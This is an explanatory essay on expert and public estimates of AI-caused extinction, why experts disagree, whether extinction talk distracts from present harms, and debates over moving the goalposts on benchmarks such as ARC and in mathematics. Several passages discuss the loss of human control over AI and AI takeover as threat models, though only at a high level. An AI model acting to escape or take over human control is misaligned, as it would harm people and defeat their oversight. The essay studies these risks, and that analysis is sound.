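*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It also quotes the results of a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The table also includes a 2026 survey of attendees at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median |
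|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 661 other AI researchers | October 2023 | The same, because humans can't control AI | 10% |
| 655 other AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
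| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The first two rows give medians of 5% and 10%, but the second should be lower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups were probably similar. The doubling exaggerates the difference between their answers, because people favour round numbers. About 47% of the first group gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of the second, and that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

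Every researcher in the survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run results of AI that outperforms people at every task. The average for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, lower than the 16.2% average on the first extinction question. One would expect it to be higher, because this question assumed that such AI would exist. Dividing up 100% may have lowered the average by reminding people of the other possible outcomes.

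The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey emphasised "baseless speculation" without specifying a mechanism. The complaint is fair, although respondents gave slightly higher estimates on the question that did name a rough mechanism, human inability to control AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, lists the results of a further round in 2024 as "coming soon".

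In the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but the groups were small. The margin of error was 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts', so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. Superforecasters have better records on events in general, which is a reason to trust them more, but Todd found that they later underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports a newer estimate from March 2026, when users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points of that.

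The 25% from AI safety leaders is high partly because people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose a career in AI safety. The question they answered also included permanent disempowerment and didn't mention AI, so it covered nuclear war and any other cause. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and one person who gave a significant chance of disempowerment put extinction below 10%.

Asking a different audience can change the result even more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Their median before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Polls that use words instead of numbers are even harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two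 thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, but "moderate" could mean 2% to one person and 30% to another.

### Why only 3% of researchers name extinction as their main worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% named existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that earlier surveys hid this by treating researchers as experts who can predict the future.

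The figure doesn't show that researchers think extinction is very unlikely, because each person could name only one worry. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came up in just 10.6% of replies. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately. A researcher who gave extinction a 5% chance might easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

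The two surveys agree quite well on the overall mood. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. It seems that many AI researchers are hopeful about their field, spend little time worrying about extinction and would nevertheless not rule it out. (Only about 5% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted completed their survey, so those who replied may not be typical.)

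### Individual estimates

| Person | When | Event | Time span or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | "Doom" | None given | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | None given | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
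| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
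| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported September 2026 | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |

Irving's and Williams's figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and Bengio's in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports Amodei's, and Semafor reports Hinton's. Axios lists LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. Christiano gave his at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

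Most of these people are estimating different things. Williams's 70%, for example, covers three years, which works out to about 33% a year. That is roughly thirty times Hubinger's annual rate, though 70% is only seven times Hubinger's overall 10%. Williams's estimate also applies only if nobody regulates or slows down AI. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of nobody doing so, and a 10% risk otherwise, his overall estimate would be 40%.

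The list is also not a fair sample. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to announce it, and newspapers have little reason to print it. A high number from somebody inside an AI company makes a better story. For example, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high".

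Hinton told CNN that people who give such figures are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". Gut feelings can be very good when people have had a lot of practice and quick feedback, as chess players have. Nobody has had practice at predicting human extinction, so Hinton's long experience with neural networks makes him a better judge of what AI might become than of whether humans would survive it.

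### Why experts disagree

Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts are highly skilled at machine learning but know little about the main ideas of AI safety. The experts fell into two camps. Those with a low p(doom) saw AI as a tool that people can control, while those with a high p(doom) saw it as an agent that people can't control. Familiarity with safety arguments explained part of the difference. This could mean that the arguments are convincing, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read them.

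In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to identify the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk that guests stated on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. The disagreements were mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or values.

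LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether future AI can be kept safe. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and defences to keep up with attacks. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that screens out manipulation by other AI systems, like a spam filter, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that keeping it safe would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs from the start for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

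Yampolskiy's argument is about keeping control of AI forever, which helps explain his 99.99% estimate. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to a cumulative risk of 99.99% after about 900 years. LeCun could accept that some disaster is likely over such a period and still think the next few decades will be safe. But the two would still disagree about whether people could recover from AI's early failures, which matters a great deal over any period.

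If the disagreement is about forecasts and causes, evidence should eventually reduce it, but discussion alone hasn't done much. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project that brought small groups of opposing experts together for months, after which their views had converged little. We would expect this result if each side's forecast depends on events that haven't happened yet.

### What 241 language models answered

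In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first question in the survey table, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause, and 88% of the answers were loss of control over AI.

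The apparent agreement among the 241 models is not strong evidence, because their estimates are not independent. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys and newspaper articles that quote 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models to give moderate, sensible-sounding answers to controversial questions. Asking another thousand models would therefore add little independent evidence.

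The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests that capable models might have some insight into what they can do, but the study doesn't show this, and price is only a rough guide to ability. More capable models may simply have absorbed more of what people worried about AI have written. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their best guess but widened the range they thought plausible, mostly by raising its upper end.

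### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but AI has never wiped out a species like ours. The second is to calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as a guess that looks more scientific because it has a number attached.

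They also argue that a good record on other questions can't show that somebody is good at predicting extinction. Epoch AI reviewed a group's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that the median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their accuracy is a reason to take their forecasts of next year's test scores seriously, but predicting extinction also requires judgements about war, politics and how people respond to danger.

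A forecaster's track record is especially uninformative about their accuracy on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, when the true chance is 1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them will happen. But even if 10% were right, there would be a 35% chance that none would happen, so the absence of all ten would be weak evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Most forecasters never answer enough questions about rare disasters for anyone to tell whether their estimates are too high.

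Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a legitimate government owes people reasons they could accept when it restricts what they may build or publish, and that somebody else's gut feeling is a poor reason.

The case against treating the numbers as measurements is convincing. A law that took effect when the average p(doom) passed 10% would be absurd, since changing the question's wording or who was asked could trigger it. But unreliable estimates don't justify assuming that the risk is close to zero. UnHerd quotes LeCun calling the idea of AI destroying humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and argues that the right response to disagreement among eminent experts is uncertainty. Someone who thought estimates of 0.1% and 20% were equally likely to be right should settle on about 10%. The result depends heavily on how much they trust each estimate. If they gave the 20% estimate only a 2% chance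 of being right, they should settle on about 0.5%.

People who defend using the numbers reply that every decision assumes one anyway. Suppose that delaying superintelligence for a few years would halve the chance of extinction, but would cost 40 million lives because new medicines would arrive later. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would save lives on average if the probability of extinction, *p*, satisfied

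*p* × 0.5 × 8 billion > 40 million,

which means a *p* above 1%. A government that refuses the delay because nobody knows the probability does exactly what it would do if it were sure that the probability was below 1%.

With these invented figures, the tournament's superforecasters would reject the delay and its AI experts would accept it, so the eightfold gap between them would matter. But someone who put the risk at 5% would make the same choice as someone who put it at 50%. Governments need to judge only which side of the threshold the risk is on, not estimate it precisely. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes this approach, asking how high a risk a well-meaning planner should accept in return for faster economic growth.

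Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that many useful measures don't depend on the probability estimate. Better computer security and screening of orders for biological materials would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero. This is a good way to choose the first few policies, but it doesn't help with expensive ones that make sense only if the risk is real. A government might refuse those even if it doesn't think the risk is small, because it may believe it has no right to impose them based on a guess. But if AI could kill everyone, a government that lets companies go ahead is also imposing a risk on its citizens, based on a guess that the risk is low enough to accept.

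## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction whatever its probability, because they think the talk itself does harm. They make four charges, often in the same article:

- It draws public attention away from the harms AI already causes.
- It draws money and laws away from those harms.
- It is marketing by companies that gain from seeming powerful.
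- It feeds an arms race, or gives a few people an excuse to take control.

All four could be true even if AI were certain to kill everyone. A firm that builds flood walls profits from fear of floods, but its profits don't make floods any more or less likely. If a source has something to gain, its word deserves less weight, but that only takes us back to what we would have believed without it and isn't evidence for the opposite view.

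Interests can also lead people to dismiss a true warning. The philosopher Huw Price gives an example in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle's booster seals wanted to delay the launch of *Challenger* because the seals could fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected to the delay, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died.

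### What the critics argue

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In an extract republished by the AI Now Institute, the editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it. They thought this helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation, and that it also let executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other communities had little say.

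In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender say they want regulators to look at harms including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They accuse AI companies of using "pseudoscientific" reports to steer regulators towards imaginary dangers.

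Bender had made a similar case with Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) was a response to a March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" moves the blame from companies to machines. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

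Hanna and Bender also claimed that language models can't reason, which AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 have disproved. But most of the harms on their list don't depend on that claim. For example, a faulty face-recognition match can put the wrong person in jail whether or not language models can reason.

### Does reading about extinction make people care less about other harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers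 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across topics.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
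|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Among that many, a few will seem true by chance, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the February increase was clearly more than chance. The May fall in perceived impact, which the critics would predict, narrowly missed the usual threshold. But it didn't appear again in June, with more participants.

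The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction reduces fear of deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of changes in newspaper coverage. Front pages have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, and a comparison with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of that replacement. The experiments also measured answers given after a few minutes' reading, whereas critics worry about years of coverage.

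Warning about extinction may not even be a very effective way to get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public action. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

More people now connect AI with extinction. New Humanist reports YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. Someone could put AI third on that list and still think extinction almost impossible. A 2024 YouGov poll measured worry more directly, and 39% of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

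### Does it take money and laws away?

A survey experiment can't show how talk of extinction affects budgets or legislation. Participants can worry about two problems at once, but regulators have to divide limited working time between them. An essay in Flux makes this point about money and attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) similarly argues for spending most of the available time and energy on more urgent risks.

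Whether fear of extinction takes money away from work on present harms depends on how much it increases the total budget. Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on overseeing AI, all of it on present harms. Fear of extinction leads it to add $30 million to that budget, but it then spends $50 million on preventing extinction. Spending on present harms falls by $20 million. If the government had added $50 million, spending on present harms would not have fallen.

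Government action so far gives the charge limited support. In 2023, ITPro Today's *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'* warned that talk of extinction drew attention away from the European Union's AI Act. The EU still adopted the act the following year, and it concentrates on high-risk uses of AI. A 2024 California bill to prevent catastrophic harms from future models failed after heavy lobbying by the industry, including OpenAI. Brookings noted that policymakers moved away from existential risks at the 2025 summit in Paris.

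Hanna and Bender's best example is from the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises that hinted at apocalyptic dangers. But Hanna and Bender don't name a law on present harms that those promises replaced. (None of these cases can show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.)

Politicians paid much more attention after Coxon's resignation. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and a British MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

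But complaints about more immediate problems were already getting results. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction. So talk of extinction hadn't crowded out every other concern, though far more voters care about electricity bills than about wrongful arrests.

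The case for dealing with present harms first has also weakened since Brookings made it in July 2025. Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time to work on alignment. By November 2026, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress.

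Some laws would help with both kinds of harm. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to have to disclose how they built a model and answer for what it did, which would also benefit people worried about extinction. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could help prevent extinction. But the overlap is only partial, since research on aligning a superintelligence doesn't help a worker whom an algorithm underpays today.

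### Is it marketing?

Warnings about AI can be useful to the people who build it. ITPro Today points out that DeepMind's founders spoke openly about the dangers of their technology when they first raised money from investors. Bender argues more broadly that the term "AI" is itself a sales pitch. She translated it as "venture capitalists, please give us money" in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

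The warnings of September 2026 were a good test of the charge that talk of extinction is advertising, because they came from Anthropic's own staff a few weeks before its share sale. They would have been strange advertisements, since Hubinger said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Semafor's satirical column *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the warnings as a problem for the lawyers who had to write the sale documents.

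Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. His OpenAI shares might gain if people came to think AI was more powerful, but he had accused OpenAI too. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so the suspicion of self-interest applies more to him.

Anthropic then repeated the warning to investors, writing in its share-sale filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. In SpaceX's filing, they took up 38 of more than 250 pages.

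The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the filing is different from a speech because a company can be legally liable for what it tells investors. That makes the filing better evidence than a slogan, but only slightly, because lawyers have good reason to list every possible danger. Investors may sue over a danger the company left out, but they are unlikely to sue because a listed disaster never happened.

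In the filing, Anthropic also presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which is much closer to marketing. On this view, the danger is a reason to invest in the company that takes it seriously. The State of AI notes that Anthropic's reputation for safety had also helped to recruit Coxon.

XTB's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. Buyers had plenty of other reasons to want shares in a fast-growing company, so this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. It also doesn't show that they disbelieved the warnings, because extinction would make all shares worthless, not just Anthropic's. An investor who thinks extinction has a 10% probability therefore has little financial reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's.

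Marketing explains fairly well why companies tolerate and sometimes repeat such warnings, but not why people believed them before there was anything to sell. Good and Vinge wrote about these dangers decades before the present companies existed. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Everyone has some interest, since Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and professors like attention. But their motives differ from the companies', and Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, MIRI, wants to stop the business that the warnings supposedly advertise.

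### Why a huge audience proves little

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, according to paddo. People also look at things they find absurd, so a view isn't an endorsement. Even real agreement on that scale could provide very little evidence.

Economists explain this with an information cascade, which is similar to the availability cascade mentioned earlier. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and each person has a private hunch about it that is right 60% of the time. People give their opinions one after another, and each hears all the earlier ones. If the first two both say that the danger is real, the third should agree even if their own hunch is that it's imaginary, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's opinion and should agree too, as should everyone after them.

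A hundred million people may end up agreeing based on the evidence of only two people, and there is a 31% chance that they are all wrong. Disbelief can cascade in the same way. If the first two people had called the danger science fiction, everyone else would have repeated that instead.

An availability cascade requires even less reasoning, because it works through repetition alone. Lichtenberg adds that chance can start one, for example if a few large accounts happen to share a post early.

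Hubinger, Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, all backed Coxon, but the four had worked at the same company and probably knew the same arguments. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but weaker than four independent opinions would be.

### Does it feed an arms race or justify too much control?

The arms-race charge has better historical support than the others, because fear of AI has helped create some of the companies now racing to build it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and told investors they had done so in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Elon Musk warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship, and now runs a rival that is also trying to build superintelligence. New Humanist argues that AI leaders tend to trust their own superintelligence to save humanity while expecting their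 rivals' to destroy it.

Governments can reason in the same way. Coxon told Axios that "excessive paranoia of China" sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. A leader who expects superintelligence to be powerful and obedient has a strong reason to build it first, but gains nothing by winning if no one can control it. Vague warnings that AI is dangerous are more likely to start a race than specific warnings about losing control, because they let people imagine that only the other side's AI is dangerous.

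Fear can also lead to bad laws at home. New Humanist warns that democracies may adopt emergency powers, as they have in other panics, and find them hard to give up. One proposal, in a 2024 report by researchers from universities, industry and civil society, was to monitor the computing power that companies use to train advanced models. The report also warned that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

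This is a serious objection to some of the remedies, even if the danger is real. But how much it matters depends on how a government writes the law. The law could limit monitoring to the few companies able to train the largest models, let them challenge decisions in court, and make the government's new powers expire unless the legislature renews them. The EU's AI Act went through a parliamentary vote and gives people a right to complain, but it has no expiry date.

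## How both sides have changed what would count as proof

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a failed test with a harder one while keeping the same conclusion. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that a language model, however large, could never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. GPT-4, released fourteen months later, answered such questions easily. LeCun kept arguing that language models don't understand the physical world, but he used other examples.

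This could be a fair response to discovering that the test was bad, though it looks like moving the goalposts. A teacher who finds that half the exam papers were missing a page can reasonably ignore the marks, good or bad. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the person would also have rejected the test if the result had supported their view. If GPT-4 had failed the table test, LeCun would presumably have counted that as evidence for his position.

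It also matters whether the person became less confident. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that AI will never do original research, and thinks a new model has a 25% chance of passing some test of it. If the model failed, the sceptic would become 90% sure. The two possible results have to average out to the 80% the sceptic started with, so if *x* is their confidence after a pass,

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × *x* = 80%,

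which makes *x* 50%. The sceptic can still propose a harder test after the model passes, but can't stay 80% sure. The same arithmetic applies to someone who treats every failure of a safety test as a sign of danger.

In December 2025, the blogger Benjamin Congdon described goalpost moving as a psychological defence. People say that AI can't do X, so there is nothing to worry about. A year later it can do X, and they say the same about Y. He adds that even a true statement about what AI can't do today is no argument about what it will do in ten years. But his own standard has risen too. He expects that in 2015 he would have called the programming agent Claude Code artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any thinking task a person can. Now he sees significant weaknesses in every leading model. Finding such weaknesses is a good reason to raise a standard, so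 people who raise theirs aren't always protecting themselves from bad news.

### "Stochastic parrots"

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, made sharper accusations the same month. He wrote that for years certain researchers had called language models "stochastic parrots" despite growing evidence to the contrary. He took the phrase to mean that a model has no representation of what a prompt means or of what the model is about to say.

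Anthropic's researchers had tested the second claim in March 2025. They examined a Claude model's internal activity as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model had represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. So the model did have some information about how the sentence would end before it started writing it.

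Sanfilippo also claimed, without evidence, that almost everybody had stopped using the phrase in 2025, but Bender, who helped coin it, was still dismissing AI's abilities in 2026. People who dropped the phrase because of the evidence were right to, and those who kept it are defending the old standard of proof, so neither group has quite moved the goalposts.

Sanfilippo's harshest charge concerned chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons its way towards an answer. Some critics say that this made language models fundamentally different, so their earlier criticism was right at the time. "They are lying," he wrote, because the architecture is the same and the model still produces one piece of text at a time. He is right about the architecture, but companies had also added a lot of reinforcement learning, which he himself credits with overcoming the shortage of training text. A critic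 who had said that predicting text would never be enough could fairly answer that companies had added something else. Whether a particular critic is being honest therefore depends on what they said beforehand.

### The ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, said beforehand what would change his mind. In 2019 he had created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it has memorised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In June 2024, when the best GPT model scored about 5%, Chollet told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which models handled tasks that were truly new to them.

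Six months later OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles, and even the cheaper version cost about $26 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet still called it a genuine breakthrough in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He thought o3 did something earlier language models couldn't, a kind of claim Sanfilippo calls a lie. Chollet's guess about how o3 worked may have been wrong, but he had named his test in advance and changed his mind when a system passed it.

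His organisation, ARC Prize, has since replaced the test twice. The latest scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the first scores on the third version come from R&D World.

| Version | Launched | Task | Early scores | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | 0% (GPT-3, in 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | Below 10% | 95.8% |
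| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games with no instructions | 0.5% or less | 100% |

The designers had said in advance what each result would mean, so this is not a clear case of moving the goalposts. Before any model had beaten the third version, Lukas Donkers, who helped design it, said that a perfect score wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, but that failure would show it hadn't (*To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*). Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, but by the arithmetic above, a pass must still make AGI seem closer.

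ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model a step change and admits to a wrong prediction. The benchmark's designers had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won, but in one set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

OpenAI had blamed the test when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up held the model back by not keeping its reasoning from one move to the next. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize checked the effect of the settings on GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the official set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize now publishes both figures because it thinks that real AGI should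 manage without OpenAI's settings.

Models took five years to do well on the first version of ARC and about five months to master the third. Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which very few people find easy. If its next test measures only those, Chollet will have to say either that AGI has arrived by his 2024 standard or that he no longer accepts that standard.

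Sanfilippo is therefore right that ARC, once a test that language models failed, is now evidence of what they can do. But it bears on only the first premise of the argument for extinction, and it is limited evidence even for that, because the games are much simpler than real life, with fixed rules and a definite end.

### Mathematics after the autumn of 2026

According to Boston Review, AI researchers have treated success in mathematics as a prestigious goal since the 1950s. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. They were wrong by decades, which gave sceptics good reason to remember the prediction.

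Fortune (2026) recounts that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. In August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) still called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The August article had limited its claim to the short term, but the claim failed within months.

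Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, replied in October in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, and that proving theorems was never its main purpose. Niels Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois then explained why no such formula exists by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and that idea transformed algebra. By this standard, the Navier–Stokes solution is a minor achievement. It relies on a specially designed outside force, which the prize rules allow, and Klainerman thinks it teaches little about real fluids. Before computers could help, he would have considered it "professional malpractice" to encourage anyone to attempt such a construction.

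It would be easy to accuse him of inventing this standard in October, but he didn't. In August, before the autumn results, he had already complained in *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026) that nobody could give a credible example of an AI that had produced new mathematical concepts. Others had said similar things before him:

- William Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer.
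- Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem of his own whose proof was straightforward. The hard part was finding the right concepts to express it.
- A symposium in the spring of 2026 reached a rough consensus that defining the right concepts was still a job for people, as reported in The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026).

But mathematicians also had another standard, which was solving open problems. The million-dollar prizes are for solutions, and *Math after AI* (2026) calls solving such problems "a prized activity". AI has now met that standard, and sceptics say the other one is what matters, which suits their position.

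Klainerman's confidence is harder to defend. He calls the autumn results impressive, but still expects people to supply the new ideas behind major improvements in AI for the foreseeable future. He can answer that he never treated proofs as the test, but he accepts that a proof may settle a conjecture through a new conceptual idea. Success at very hard proofs should therefore make success at finding new concepts seem at least somewhat more likely.

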